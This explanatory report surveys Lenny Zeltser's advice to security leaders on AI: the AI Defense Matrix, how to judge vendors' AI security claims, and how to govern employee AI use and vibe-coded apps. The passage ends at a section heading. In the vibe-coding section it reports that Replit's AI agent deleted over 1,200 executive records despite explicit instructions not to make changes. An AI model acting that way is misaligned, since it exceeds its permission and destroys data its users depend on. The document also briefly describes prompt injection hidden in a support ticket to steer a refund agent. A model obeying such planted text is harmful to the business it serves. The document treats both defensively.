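# Lenny Zeltser's guidance for security leaders on adopting and governing AI

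## Who Lenny Zeltser is and how he divides up AI security

Lenny Zeltser is a cybersecurity executive and teacher who writes practical advice, mainly for chief information security officers (CISOs), the executives responsible for their organizations' security programs. In 2026 he turned much of his writing to AI, covering how to judge security products marketed as AI, how to govern employees' use of AI, and how much authority to give AI agents, meaning software in which an AI model chooses steps and uses tools to pursue a goal. Most of this writing is free on his site.

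Zeltser started out as a Unix and then a Windows administrator, according to SANS Institute's profile page *Lenny Zeltser*. He went on to create REMnux, a Linux toolkit for analyzing malicious software. He also created a malware analysis course for SANS, a company that trains security professionals, where he is a Faculty Fellow. In *Security Leadership with a Business Mindset*, Zeltser describes his product work, which included building a managed security service at NCR for businesses that thought they couldn't afford protection and leading product management at a startup that Rapid7 later acquired. The startup was apparently Minerva Labs, based on Dark Reading's *Lenny Zeltser*.

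He then joined Axonius, which sells software for managing a company's technology assets, as vice president of product. He created the CISO role there and took it himself. He appears to have left that role. His site's biography still listed him as CISO in May 2026, but by December he was describing the work in the past tense. He names no current employer, though he mentions helping organizations "secure AI and put it to work."

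Zeltser has both bought and sold security products. In a July 2026 post, he recalls that as a buyer he wanted to know whether a vendor would keep innovating after he had committed, and whether a startup would still exist in two or five years. As a product leader, he wanted to know what competitive pressure his roadmap had to withstand. His experience planning products is useful for assessing vendors' claims, because he knows that a planned feature may be far from working. Having done both jobs, he often writes for buyers and vendors at once, so a buyer should notice which passages are meant for vendors.

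### Securing AI, or using AI for security

Vendors sell two different things as "AI security," and nearly all of Zeltser's other advice depends on distinguishing them. Security for AI means products and practices that defend AI systems, such as models, prompts and agents. AI-enabled security products use AI to defend ordinary assets, such as laptops, networks or code.

Zeltser tells them apart by the asset that the product protects. He classes a system that watches a corporate network for intruders as network security, even if it uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to sort the alerts. A filter that screens what goes into a company's own chatbot is security for AI. It might look for prompt injection, which means instructions hidden in content that an AI reads, meant to make it act for an attacker. A CISO who treats buying the alert sorter as securing the company's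 AI leaves the chatbot as exposed as before.

The test works well for networks, models and agents, but it is harder to apply to code. A scanner that uses AI to find bugs in ordinary software belongs in a different category from one that uses the same capability on AI-generated code. If people and AI tools edit the same files in a repository, the scanner's category depends mostly on what the vendor designed it to catch.

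### The AI Defense Matrix

Zeltser built a map on this distinction with Sounil Yu, a former chief security scientist at Bank of America. It grew out of RSAC 2026, a large security industry conference. Vendors there told him they secured AI or used AI for security, "sometimes in the same sentence," he wrote for SANS. After a day on the expo floor, he could not tell which pitches matched controls his program needed.

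Yu already had a tool for this kind of confusion, the Cyber Defense Matrix, which dates from 2016. A short reference entry, *Cyber Defense Matrix*, describes it as a five-by-five grid that crosses devices, applications, networks, data and users with five kinds of defensive work. Security teams use it to see what their products cover. The two men agreed to leave AI-enabled products in the old grid, since those products defend old assets, and to draw a new grid for AI itself.

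Zeltser and Yu also wanted a single view of AI security. In *Making Sense of Security for AI*, Zeltser argues that each of the many existing frameworks covers only one part of the subject. One lists components to protect, another ranks application risks, and a third specifies management controls. He and Yu cross-referenced their grid to the other frameworks so that teams could keep using them.

The columns come from the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, which sorts security work into six functions:

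- Govern: decide who owns the risk, what the policy is and how much risk to take.
- Identify: find out what the organization has and what threatens it.
- Protect: put safeguards in place.
- Detect: find and analyze attacks.
- Respond: act on an incident.
- Recover: restore normal operation.

Yu's older grid has no Govern column. The rows are eight classes of AI asset, here under their current names.

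| Asset class | What it includes | Counterpart in the older grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Workload Platforms | Servers and software that train or run models, and the supply chain that delivers models to them | Devices |
| AI Coding and Orchestration Tools | Coding assistants and agent software on employees' machines, with their plugins, settings and standing instructions | Devices |
| AI-Generated Code | Code that AI tools write, including apps that employees create outside the normal release process | Applications |
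| AI Traffic | Prompts, tool calls and model downloads moving between the company and AI services, plus the gateways that steer them | Networks |
| AI Model | The model itself, whether the company hosts it or uses a provider's | Data |
| Training Data | Datasets for training and later adjusting a model | Data |
| Runtime AI Data | What an AI system works from while running, such as prompts, retrieved documents and memory | Data |
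| AI Agent Identities | Agents as account holders, with their credentials, permissions and chains of delegation | Users |

Two of these names have changed since the May 2026 version, and readers will see both the old and new ones. "AI Orchestration Tools" became "AI Coding and Orchestration Tools," and "AI Gateways and Routers" became "AI Traffic," which shifts the emphasis from the equipment to what passes through it. More changes are likely, since Zeltser told SANS readers that he and Yu were "not certain" they had grouped the eight classes correctly.

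In *The AI Defense Matrix*, Zeltser and Yu give an asset a row only if defending it takes AI-specific considerations, processes or tools. A server that runs a language model qualifies because generic hardening misses risks in how the server loads model files. An earlier draft had a row for raw graphics processors and software containers, but Zeltser and Yu removed it under this rule. In close cases, two assets share a row when the same team defends both with the same tools, so a model on the company's own servers is in the same row as one that it rents from a provider.

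The rule oddly leaves no separate row for employees pasting company data into chatbots, which may be a CISO's main worry. Zeltser and Yu considered "Human Using AI" and "Workforce AI Tools" as rows but rejected both, reasoning that the controls resemble those for any other software. However, the AI Traffic row includes connections to AI services the company hasn't approved, where much of the pasted data would go. AI features inside other vendors' business software also have no row of their own, and Zeltser and Yu spread them over several. The reasoning is consistent, but the rows only partly cover two of a CISO's most ordinary AI problems.

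### What a cell holds

Each of the 48 cells pairs one asset class with one function. Its entry is a few words long and can describe a kind of control, an objective or a typical tool. Some entries are documents someone has to write, such as a policy, and others are things a company can buy. In the May version, three entries begin with the word "Generic." For example, the entry for recovering an AI-workload platform is "Generic platform restore." Ordinary tools are enough for that cell, but the row was included because at least one of its other cells needs AI-specific defense.

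A security team marks each cell of the grid as covered, partial or absent, then turns the absent cells into a plan for closing the gaps. Zeltser and Yu also suggest treating progress from left to right as a sign of maturity. That seems debatable, because a company already running agents may need a way to cut one off immediately more than it needs a finished policy.

Some evidence supports their advice to begin with Govern. In the summer of 2026, the two surveyed over 300 security professionals. One in eight said leaders shared accountability for AI security with no primary owner, and another one in eight said accountability wasn't settled. Respondents in the latter group were about twice as likely as those with an accountable CISO to report no dedicated control for any AI asset. But that group was small, and people chose whether to respond. A company that barely uses AI might also reasonably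 have neither an owner nor controls.

The AI Agent Identities row shows how the grid works. Suppose a retailer gives an agent access to its customer-support system and lets it issue small refunds.

- Govern: the retailer writes a policy on agent identities, with standards for who may authorize an agent and for what.
- Identify: it puts the refund agent on an inventory of agents and other non-human account holders. Without the inventory, nobody may remember the agent once the employee who set it up has left.
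- Protect: it gives the agent its own credentials and limits them to support tickets and refunds. The credentials expire quickly, so a stolen one is soon worthless. The entry here includes OAuth, a standard that lets one program act inside another without holding a user's password.
- Detect: it monitors what the agent does, and checks whether the permissions in use have drifted from those it approved. An agent that starts reading payroll files should set off an alarm.
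- Respond: it revokes the credentials, quarantines the agent and ends its open sessions.
- Recover: it issues the agent a new identity.

Much of this is what companies already do for employees' accounts. Zeltser and Yu argue for a separate row because agents generate short-lived credentials in high volume and one agent may pass its authority to another. They say traditional identity systems were not made to narrow permissions at each step of such a chain. That matters most at Respond, because revoking the refund agent's credentials accomplishes little if a second agent still holds authority that the first one passed on.

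The row doesn't protect against a customer who hides instructions in a support ticket, because an agent that obeys them is still the right agent with valid credentials. The defense against that attack is in the Runtime AI Data row, and the testing for it is grouped with the orchestration tools. Protecting one agent therefore takes at least three rows, and a team that assigns each row to a different owner will need someone to consider them together. The grid also doesn't determine how large a refund the agent may issue without a person's approval. Zeltser has a separate tool for that kind of decision, the Security Autonomy Matrix.

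### Acceptable insecurity

Few companies could fill all 48 cells, and Zeltser doesn't ask them to. Which gaps a company can leave open depends on what he calls acceptable insecurity, the security risk that an organization chooses to live with. The idea started with a friend's remark that a CISO's job is to let in "just the right amount of insecurity," which echoed the views of Ian Amit. Zeltser defends it in *The Chief Insecurity Officer* by arguing that work requires information to flow and people to click links, and that colleagues stop involving the security team if they expect it to get in the way.

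Zeltser proposes three steps and a way to check each. First, a leader learns how fast the business wants to move, and should be able to name the quarter's product launches and the security decisions that could delay them. Second, the leader defines how much insecurity the organization can absorb, and should be able to explain to the chief financial officer why one risk is acceptable and another isn't. Third, the leader measures the gap between the actual state and the acceptable one, in both directions.

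"In both directions" extends the usual idea of risk appetite by counting a control that is too strict as a defect, just like a missing one. Zeltser's example is a marketing team that wants an AI writing tool. The security review takes six weeks, and by the second week half the team has signed up with personal email addresses. The strict process has created more exposure than a quick, conditional approval might have, and the security team may not know. Zeltser wants leaders to be able to detect such a workaround and explain whether it is acceptable.

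This leads him to support AI adoption while managing its risk. He tells security leaders to ask what the business would lose by delaying, which data AI tools may access and what oversight they require. His stated principles include saying yes to the business and knowing when to press on security and when to pull back.

Zeltser reasons from experience and offers no data showing that security leaders who think this way get better results. He also leaves some of the hardest questions unanswered. For example, he asks whether a team can acceptably feed customer-support tickets containing names and account numbers into a language model, both with and without redacting those details, but he leaves the answers to the reader. The finance-chief check is also weak here, because the account numbers that might leak belong to customers, and a risk that falls mostly on outsiders can be easy to justify to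 a chief financial officer.

### Commercial interests

Zeltser spent years at Axonius, a security vendor. The headline of an Axonius blog post has since announced an "AI Workforce" of virtual workers for security teams, so his former employer sells AI-enabled security, the category he and Yu left in the older grid. He also teaches for SANS, which sells security training and published his introduction to the matrix.

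Yu has a more direct interest. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Knostic, according to the National Security Institute's *Sounil Yu*, although siberX's *Sounil Yu* lists him as chief AI safety officer. Knostic sells controls on what workplace AI systems may reveal to each employee, and it raised about $16 million in spring 2025, according to Virginia Business's *Knostic raises $16m to secure generative AI data* (2025). Yu also advises many startups, according to ISSA's *Sounil Yu*.

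Knostic's products address areas the matrix covers, and both the company and the matrix use the term "oversharing." In the May version, the Identify entry for Runtime AI Data includes an inventory of "LLM-oversharing," meaning cases where a language model reveals more than the person asking should see. Knostic advertises a free test for oversharing on its website. The problem is real, and there is no sign that Yu wrote the entry to suit his company. Still, a buyer who finds that cell empty should know that Yu, one of the matrix's two authors, sells a product for it.

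The rule for rows in the *AI Defense Matrix* could also benefit anyone selling new security tools, because Zeltser and Yu maintain that traditional tools cannot adequately defend any of the eight classes. However, Zeltser notes in his article on the AI security market that AI-generated code "is still code," that training data is still data, and that established security firms have extended their existing products to both. The two men also give the matrix away under a license that lets anyone copy and rework it, so a team that distrusts a row can remove it.

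## How to judge AI security products and vendors' claims

In his July 2026 buyer's guide, Zeltser tells security leaders to list the cells of the AI Defense Matrix that matter for their own AI systems, check which of those cells their current products cover, and only then evaluate new products. He also gives them five questions to ask vendors, based on patterns he noticed while he and Yu were deciding which products belonged in the AI Defense Matrix Catalog, their public list of products that defend AI.

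As an example of how the questions apply, suppose the retailer with the refund agent hears from a vendor of network detection software, which watches a company's traffic for intruders. The software includes an AI assistant for triage, which sorts alerts by whether they deserve an analyst's attention, and the vendor sells the package as "AI security."

### The five questions

Zeltser first asks which AI asset the product protects, a question based on his distinction between the two kinds of "AI security." The vendor should name the asset using the matrix's terms. General-purpose governance platforms tend to fail this test because they manage risk workflows across the business and don't defend any AI asset.

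The retailer's vendor would have to answer "your network." Even if the software is excellent, a customer could still hide instructions for the refund agent in a support ticket. If the vendor adds that the software also spots employees' connections to unapproved AI services, that capability does count as security for AI, in the AI Traffic row. The retailer can give credit for it and still reject the security-for-AI label for the rest of the product.

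Zeltser then asks whether the product is useful on its own. Some "products" are one setting in a larger platform, such as a toggle that sends a model's output through another company's safety filter. He doesn't object to buying a feature, but he wants the buyer to evaluate it together with the platform it needs. Here, the triage assistant reads only alerts from the vendor's own sensors, so the retailer would have to replace its current detection software to use it. The retailer should include the cost of switching platforms in its evaluation, since that may be far higher than the price of the assistant.

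Asking what is available now exposes vendors who describe planned features in the present tense. Zeltser tells buyers to ask for a delivery date, documentation and reference customers they can talk to. Anyone who buys an unfinished feature should know what recourse they have if it never ships. In the demo the retailer saw, the assistant cut an infected laptop off from the network by itself. When pressed, the vendor admits the feature is due next spring. The retailer can leave the feature out of its comparison, or write the delivery date and a right to cancel into the contract.

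The word "agent" deserves similar scrutiny. In Computer Weekly's *Answers to key questions about AI in IT security*, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, points out that a feature isn't necessarily an AI agent just because it calls a language model to summarize an incident. An agent has a specific task and keeps track of its work over several steps.

Buyers may also already own what a vendor is offering. Established vendors acquire startups, add the technology to their platforms and sell the result under a new name. Another team in the company may already be running the control. Zeltser advises mapping current products to the matrix and asking existing vendors what they have added for AI. Buyers are most likely to find coverage in the rows that resemble older assets, such as AI-generated code, which Snyk and Semgrep cover, and AI-workload platforms, which Wiz and Tenable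 cover. Many companies seem to look there first, since Zeltser reports from his survey with Yu that organizations most often secure AI with general-purpose tools they already have. The retailer might find that the company monitoring its laptops turned on a triage assistant in its last update.

Finally, Zeltser asks what evidence supports each claim and how much checking the buyer will have to do. A promising product may have no product pages and may be described only in press coverage. He tells buyers to request documentation and run a proof of concept before relying on the product. If the retailer's vendor says the assistant halves investigation time, citing a case study on its own website, the retailer should ask how the customer in the study measured the time and whether it can speak to that customer.

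### When the vendor is a startup

Zeltser doesn't rule out startups that have little evidence for their claims. He argues that in such a fast-moving market, a startup can ship an innovative product before it has outside validation or complete documentation. An early customer may also become a design partner and influence what the startup builds next. But the buyer has to do more of the validation itself.

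This advice is hard to reconcile with the question about availability. Zeltser treats a website that offers a sales call instead of product details as a hint that the product may not exist yet, but he also accepts that a good startup may share its documentation only through its sales team. A buyer can't distinguish the two cases from outside. Asking for a working copy is probably the quickest way to find out, but this helps little if the buyer lacks the staff to test it. A design partner's influence may not last either, since an acquirer can drop the roadmap the partner helped write.

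### What the catalog shows

Zeltser and Yu apply some of the same tests to the whole market in their catalog. They list a product only if it defends AI systems and is generally available or in public preview, so a listed product may still be unfinished. They use AI tools to check vendors' claims against public sources, and they accept contributions from the community.

Each match between a product and a cell is a coverage claim. Zeltser and Yu record how central each claim is to the product's purpose, and they class about a third as "secondary" or "adjacent," meaning the product supports that area but has a different main purpose. This distinction is useful because most of the products cover three or more cells, and only 16 cover just one. Zeltser suggests asking vendors that pitch broad coverage what they built the product to do and what they added later, then comparing the answers with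 the catalog entry.

Public sources can confirm that a vendor documents a feature, but they rarely show how well it works. A vendor that documents more may also end up with more coverage claims than an equally capable rival. Yu's commercial interest is relevant to the catalog too, because he helps maintain it.

In July 2026, Zeltser counted 239 products across the 48 cells. Almost half were in one cell, protecting runtime AI data, and more than a quarter of the cells were empty. There were 312 coverage claims for Protect, 302 for Detect and 202 for Identify. Only nine products covered any part of Respond, and two covered Recover. He and Yu searched for more but mostly found announcements, planned features and general recovery tools with an AI label.

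Zeltser argues that products cluster where technology can do the work. He takes this from Yu, who observed that in ordinary security, Identify and Protect rely heavily on technology, while Detect, Respond and Recover depend increasingly on people. For example, deciding whether to shut down a refund agent during a busy sale takes someone who knows what the shutdown would cost. Govern has few products partly because it consists mostly of human decisions, and partly because the catalog leaves out general governance software.

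This fits the steep drop after Detect but doesn't explain the whole pattern. If only technology's role mattered, Identify should have more claims than Detect, but it has a third fewer. One reason might be that most filters for runtime AI data both block and report, so one product adds a claim in two columns.

Some of the gaps also result from the matrix's design. The three cells that Zeltser and Yu labeled "generic" in May are all under Respond or Recover, and the catalog excludes the ordinary tools that would fill them. Vendors may also build response products once more customers have had AI incidents. So an empty cell is weak evidence that technology can't help there.

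### Choosing in a crowded cell

Most of the products fall into four clusters, and Zeltser has several questions for each. The table gives the question from each cluster that a vendor would find hardest to answer with a polished demo.

| Cluster | What the products do | Question to press |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI runtime guardrails | Filter what enters and leaves a model, redact sensitive data and flag policy violations | What happens to our AI application when your service goes down? |
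| Agent identity and access | Manage agents' credentials and permissions | How quickly can we revoke a misbehaving agent's credentials, and what happens to authority it has already passed on? |
| Model scanning and posture | Check model files for tampering, test models for weaknesses and list which ones run where | Can our team turn the findings into fixes? |
| Orchestration and MCP security | Secure agent software, its plugins and its connections through MCP, a standard for linking AI to tools | How do you detect an agent acting outside its scope? |

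The guardrail question matters because the filter sits between the customer and the model. If the filter fails, either the application stops or messages go through unchecked, and the retailer should decide in advance which it prefers. The question about fixes is hardest for companies that rent their models, because they can't repair the flaws a scanner finds. The results may only give them reasons to complain or switch providers.

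Zeltser also quotes the security writer Frank Wang, who says the industry hasn't worked out which guardrails it should enforce. A product that enforces its rules perfectly could therefore still protect the company poorly.

### Acquisitions and empty cells

More than one in ten products in the catalog have already been acquired. Zeltser expects more consolidation and cites Mike Privette's analysis of three years of security funding. AI security of both kinds accounted for 9% of the deals but only 3% of the money, which Privette reads as a sign that established vendors are absorbing the field. Zeltser wants buyers to ask before signing what the contract says about a change of ownership, whether they can take their data with them, and how they would migrate if another vendor absorbed the product.

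A case in SC Media shows the risk of leaving this until later. A Fortune 500 security team spent nine months deploying a platform whose vendor had entered acquisition talks before the two sides signed off on a proof of concept. The CISO learned of the deal from a news alert. The company had to repeat its procurement and temporarily lacked full coverage. Vendors rarely disclose such talks, so contract terms probably protect a buyer better than asking the vendor directly about its plans.

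When a cell is empty, Zeltser advises leaders to devise a process with a named owner rather than wait for a product. The retailer could make one person responsible for a plan that covers who may shut off the refund agent, how staff will handle refunds while it is off, and how to find and reverse the bad ones. A few products have begun to appear in the nearly empty columns. Rubrik Agent Cloud rolls back agents' actions, and Hirundo offers to make a model "unlearn" material as a form of recovery. Zeltser still treats response and recovery mainly as work for people, written procedures and the recovery tools a company already has.

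Zeltser also runs Cyber Company Profiles, a free site that covers several hundred security vendors. AI tools gather public information about each company, answer a fixed set of questions and score the answers. He built the site because general AI assistants gave him different answers on each run, which made companies impossible to compare. The site rates each company's market readiness as Emerging, Established or Advanced relative to the others analyzed so far. Companies don't pay for coverage.

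Zeltser acknowledges that the AI can misread a source and that a company doing good work quietly will get a thinner profile. He advises treating a profile as one perspective. The scores cover strategy and competitive position, so a high score could help the retailer guess whether a vendor will last, but it wouldn't show whether the vendor's software catches attacks.

### Finding out whether it works

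The five questions can establish what a product is and whether it exists, but buyers need to test it on their own systems to learn how well it works. Zeltser agrees, and he notes that products within a cluster differ more in daily operation than in demos. However, he gives little guidance on how to run a trial or what to measure.

Forrester's criteria help here, especially for the retailer, because they concern generative AI features inside ordinary security tools. The retailer can use Zeltser's question about assets to recognize that it is looking at a network product, but the question doesn't help much in judging the product's AI. Forrester's *Gold Rush Or Fool’s Gold?* divides the judgment into utility, trust and cost.

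Utility means whether the feature improves an analyst's work. The full criteria are in a report for Forrester's clients, but Cynet, a security vendor, has published a summary, *AI Trash or Security Operations Treasure?*. According to Cynet, Forrester rates chatbots and automatic incident summaries among the least useful features, below triage and investigation agents built into analysts' existing workflow.

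However, the 31 vendors of application security tools surveyed separately for Forrester's *The Future Of AppSec May Be Autonomous* put summarization among the features their customers adopt most. Both findings could be right, since the tools differ and customers may adopt a feature that saves them little time. The retailer should measure the time saved and give little weight to how often people use the feature.

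To assess trust, Forrester looks for accurate and repeatable answers, a clear account of the steps behind each one, and security for the AI itself. It advises buyers to ask how the vendor checks accuracy. Some vendors rely on customers to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which Forrester considers a poor way to ensure correct answers. Others compare the output with a set of known correct answers, or have researchers check a sample. A second language model can check far more output, but it can also be wrong. Forrester most favors having experts validate every response, although this depends on the experts being right and mainly happens when the vendor runs the tool for its customers as a service.

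Forrester (2026) compared seven detection and response platforms and concluded that the most important difference between their AI agents was how vendors tested and validated them. Zeltser's question about evidence can cover testing and validation, but a buyer who checked only documentation and reference customers would miss this difference.

For the trial, Computer Weekly's *AI claims are cheap* recommends asking for data on false positives (harmless events the tool flags) and false negatives (attacks it misses). False negatives are easy to hide. Suppose the retailer's network produces 10,000 alerts in a month, of which 20 point to real attacks. The assistant closes 9,000 alerts as harmless, including two that point to real attacks. The vendor can truthfully report that more than 99.9% of the closures were correct, even though the assistant missed a tenth of the attacks.

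Twenty attacks is also a small sample. The assistant's true miss rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 32%, so the retailer should add simulated attacks to the trial. The retailer's analysts should judge the same alerts without seeing the assistant's verdicts. The retailer should also submit some alerts twice, because generative AI can give different answers to the same question.

Independent laboratories may eventually take over some of this work. SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology* (2026) is a test plan for products that defend AI by analyzing the intent and context of prompts and tool calls. A laboratory can run the same attacks against many products, which few buyers have the resources to do. But it can't reproduce the retailer's support tickets and refund rules, so its results would be most useful for deciding which products to try.

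Zeltser's five questions leave out two ordinary purchasing matters, price and what happens to the buyer's data, although he does raise the data question for guardrails. A triage assistant may send network logs to an outside model provider, and Computer Weekly advises finding out who can see the data and whether anyone trains models on it. On price, Cynet describes options ranging from fully bundled to a charge per prompt, and says agents that start work without a user's request make costs harder to predict. If the retailer paid for each investigation, its bill could jump during an attack, when alerts multiply. A pilot at full alert volume would give it a realistic bill before signing.

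## How to govern employees' use of AI and the AI in business software

AI also enters a company through employees who sign up for chatbots and through vendors who add AI features to software the company already runs. In *The CISO's Mindset*, an essay from early 2025 or before, Zeltser expects security leaders to work with IT and legal colleagues to evaluate and perhaps adopt "a diverse set of immature AI products." The CISO checks whether a product's use of AI meets the company's data security requirements. If it doesn't, the CISO can propose a less risky way to connect the product to the company's systems.

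He doesn't go into more detail, but suppose the retailer's accounting software gains an assistant that answers questions about invoices. The legal team can check whether the contract lets the vendor train models on the invoices, and IT knows what else the software connects to. If the retailer's rules forbid sending suppliers' bank details to outside AI providers, the CISO could suggest keeping the assistant but hiding that field from it.

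Zeltser's advice fits a product that a colleague proposes to buy, but a vendor can also add an AI assistant in a routine update, and someone has to notice it before the company can govern it. Zylo, which sells tools for managing software subscriptions, reported in 2025 that 77% of IT leaders had discovered AI features or applications running without IT's awareness. The security executives quoted in Salesforce's *CISOs’ Perspectives on Trust, Resilience, and Governing AI* suggest an AI council to judge every new AI feature that vendors introduce. Its members would be the CISO, the chief information officer and the deputy general counsel, so it would bring together the three departments Zeltser names. But a company with hundreds of applications would soon have a backlog, so the council might do better to review only features that can read sensitive data.

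Zeltser doesn't appear to have published a sample policy for employees' use of AI. The closest thing is a set of questions in his essay on acceptable insecurity, such as whether existing policies block low-risk experiments and whether sensitive data is flowing to unapproved tools.

According to IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, 66% of CISOs have a dedicated AI policy, but 71% haven't tested their AI systems at all. Zeltser cites a 2026 SANS survey in which 39% of organizations said they used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy.

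A ban would be the simplest policy, but a company with a ban still needs a way to find out who is ignoring it. Brooke Johnson, an executive at the software company Ivanti, told Fortune (2025) that nearly a third of people who use generative AI at work hide it completely from management. She argues that bans make employees better at hiding it. Prince (2026), in *How C-Suite Leaders Are Taming Shadow AI*, cites a Gartner survey in which 69% of organizations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Neither figure shows that bans fail to reduce use. For example, a company with one rule-breaker among a thousand employees would count toward the 69%.

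### Apps that employees build with AI

Zeltser's most detailed advice on employees' use of AI concerns vibe coding, or building software by describing to an AI what the software should do. *Security Governance at the Speed of Vibe Coding* concentrates on employees who aren't engineers, such as a finance employee who saves hours of manual work by building a tool that checks whether two sets of records agree. Zeltser wants security teams to make such tools safer without slowing people down.

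Zeltser draws on two earlier changes. When business software moved online, departments could subscribe to it without going through IT, and security teams took years to work out a response. In his account, the teams that approved it with conditions gained influence over how colleagues adopted it. They found out what people were using and reviewed riskier vendors more closely. Teams that didn't adapt lost track of what software was in use.

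The other change was continuous deployment, or releasing software in small, frequent updates. Zane Lackey, the first CISO of the online marketplace Etsy, saw developers release code dozens of times a day, which was too fast for traditional security reviews. But the same speed let his team fix flaws in minutes instead of waiting for a quarterly release. Zeltser concludes that catching and fixing problems quickly works better than trying to prevent every one.

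I think the Etsy comparison is weaker than it looks, because Etsy had engineers who understood the code and an established way to release a fix. A finance employee might ask the AI for a repair, but only after someone notices the flaw. Even a quick repair doesn't help much if the app has already leaked the company's bank records.

Zeltser also describes four problems that the rules for online software didn't address:

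- An app loses its owner when the person who built it changes jobs, and no vendor is there to maintain it.
- People who build with AI may overestimate how secure the result is.
- Nobody with security expertise takes part in building the app, whereas software vendors typically involve such people and undergo outside testing.
- The app often runs on a hosting platform, such as Replit, that the company hasn't vetted and doesn't monitor.

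The ownership problem is older than AI. Many finance departments depend on spreadsheets whose creators left long ago, though those spreadsheets aren't usually accessible from the public internet.

### How strong the evidence is

Zeltser cites a 2026 report by Retool in which 60% of respondents said they had built software outside IT oversight in the past year. Retool sells a platform for building internal software, so its respondents may be more likely than most employees to build software. The figure, as Zeltser gives it, also doesn't separate apps made with AI from other software, or risky apps from harmless ones. It supports his claim that security teams have a blind spot, but it isn't enough to estimate the damage.

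He supports the claim about overconfidence with a 2022 Stanford experiment. Its 47 participants worked on security-related programming tasks, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used OpenAI's Codex, which is far behind current coding models, so a CISO can't use the experiment to judge how secure AI-written code is today.

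Zeltser adds that the participants who trusted the AI most had the worst results. That finding is harder to interpret, because the researchers could control who got the assistant but not who trusted it. Weaker programmers may have trusted it more and also written worse code. He reasons that non-developers must be even less able to build securely. That's plausible, but without AI the finance employee would probably have used a spreadsheet, and the experiment didn't compare apps with spreadsheets.

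Newer evidence comes mostly from security companies. SecurityWeek's *Everybody Is Vibe Coding But Nobody Told the Security Team* cites Veracode research that found that 45% of AI-generated code contained flaws from the OWASP Top 10, a standard list of serious weaknesses in web applications. It also reports that RedAccess researchers found more than 5,000 vibe-coded apps with virtually no security or login requirement. About 40% of them exposed sensitive data, such as medical information and financial records, which the researchers could see without breaking into anything.

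The RedAccess result is the most relevant to the finance employee, because an app with no login can expose everything in it even if its code is otherwise sound. But it doesn't establish how common the problem is, since the researchers looked at apps with public addresses and some of the builders may have been hobbyists. In Aikido's *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026), one in five respondents reported a serious incident linked to AI code. The 450 respondents were security leaders, developers and application security engineers, so the result is weak evidence about apps built in a finance department.

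### Taking a reconciliation tool through the remedies

Suppose a finance employee at the retailer builds an app that matches bank payments to suppliers' invoices. She hosts it on Replit under her own account, and within two months her department needs it to close the books.

Zeltser would start by giving one person authority over all such apps, across IT, security, legal and privacy. Otherwise an app could easily end up with no owner, because IT never installed it and the security team never reviewed it. The owner will still need help from other departments. In separate advice on dividing security work, Zeltser suggests listing the one-time and ongoing tasks, then agreeing who will handle each.

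The owner then has to find the app. Zeltser doesn't expect employees to register what they build, so he recommends finding apps automatically through network monitoring, software on employees' computers, and reports from approved hosting platforms. He wants the resulting inventory to show what data each app uses, where it runs, what permissions it has, and who owns it.

Danelle Au, a marketing executive at the security vendor Cylake, raises a serious objection to this in SecurityWeek. Tools that monitor connections to online services can show that an employee visited Replit, but not what she deployed there, what data it holds or whether it requires a login. Those are among the main details Zeltser wants in the inventory. A hosting platform's reports could supply them, but the retailer won't get reports about an employee's personal account.

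Au suggests scanning the main vibe-coding platforms for company apps that anyone can reach. She also recommends browser security tools, which can detect an employee uploading data and deploying an app. Her third suggestion is to set up alerts for when someone connects company credentials to an unregistered app. Each method has gaps. For example, a scan can miss an app whose name and address don't mention the retailer, and a browser tool works only on browsers the company manages. The owner could also ask each department which tools it relies on at the end of the month, which would probably have uncovered this app.

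Once the app is in the inventory, the retailer can plan for the employee's departure. Zeltser recommends recording who built each app and when it was last updated, then flagging it for review when that person leaves or changes roles. Someone can then take it over or retire it. Whoever takes over the reconciliation app will need a description of what it should do, since even its builder may never have read the code.

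How much oversight an app needs depends on its data and the infrastructure it touches. A dashboard of public marketing data needs little, but the reconciliation app handles financial records, so Zeltser would have the employee work with a security or IT expert. He doesn't specify how many tiers to use or what separates them. Sorting apps only by data and infrastructure could also miss one that handles no sensitive data but would halt the department's work if it broke.

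Zeltser wants the platforms where employees build apps to check automatically for outside components with known flaws and for passwords or keys left in the code, and to limit each app's permissions. But in a sponsored post on the site of ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and security, the training company QA warns that AI-generated code can pass such scans and still have flaws in its business logic or in who can access what. The reconciliation app might pass every scan while matching one payment to two invoices, or while showing suppliers' bank details to the whole company. The expert and the finance employee would have to test for those mistakes together.

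Finally, the retailer can limit what the app can access. Zeltser recommends narrow OAuth tokens instead of broad keys, so the app could read invoices and payments but couldn't change them or open payroll. This may be his most dependable remedy, because the retailer controls access to its own systems wherever the app runs. Limiting access also protects against mistakes by the AI that builds the app. SecurityWeek reports that Replit's AI agent deleted more than 1,200 executive records despite explicit instructions not to make changes. A read-only connection would have blocked the deletion.

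Tokens don't help if the employee exports the invoices to a file and uploads it, because the app then never connects to the retailer's systems. To catch that, the retailer would have to monitor uploads to vibe-coding platforms, which Au also recommends.

### Guardrails or prior approval

Zeltser calls his approach "guardrails, not gates." He argues that requiring approval in advance doesn't work when employees build apps outside the usual process. Lee Kaiser, CISO of Highspring, takes nearly the opposite view in the Salesforce discussion. He says the number of listed AI applications has grown from 10,000 to more than 50,000, so the only manageable strategy is to deny everything except what a governance council approves. Since no security team can evaluate 50,000 applications, this strategy would reduce the work to a feasible level by limiting it to the few dozen that employees need.

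An article published by SANS Institute is even more permissive than Zeltser's guidance. It recommends "Yes unless red-flagged" as the default and says security teams should approve 60% of routine requests. That target seems hard to justify, since the right approval rate depends on what employees ask for.

Kaiser and Zeltser disagree less than their slogans suggest. Kaiser is talking about applications that other companies sell, which a council can review before anyone uses them. A vibe-coded app doesn't exist until an employee makes it, so a council can't list it in advance. The retailer could therefore block unapproved hosting platforms, approve one that requires a login and scans code by default, and let employees build there without asking. Zeltser's remedies already depend partly on approved platforms. His requirement that employees work with an expert on sensitive data is also a gate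 if it applies before the app is used.

The remaining disagreement is about which mistakes do more harm. Prior approval delays useful work, and if it is slow, employees may turn to personal devices that the company can't block. Guardrails let some unsafe apps run until someone finds them. Prior approval seems worth the delay for medical records, because a leak can't be undone, but it would be excessive for a dashboard of public data. Neither Zeltser nor Kaiser offers data comparing companies that chose different approaches.

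### What security professionals report

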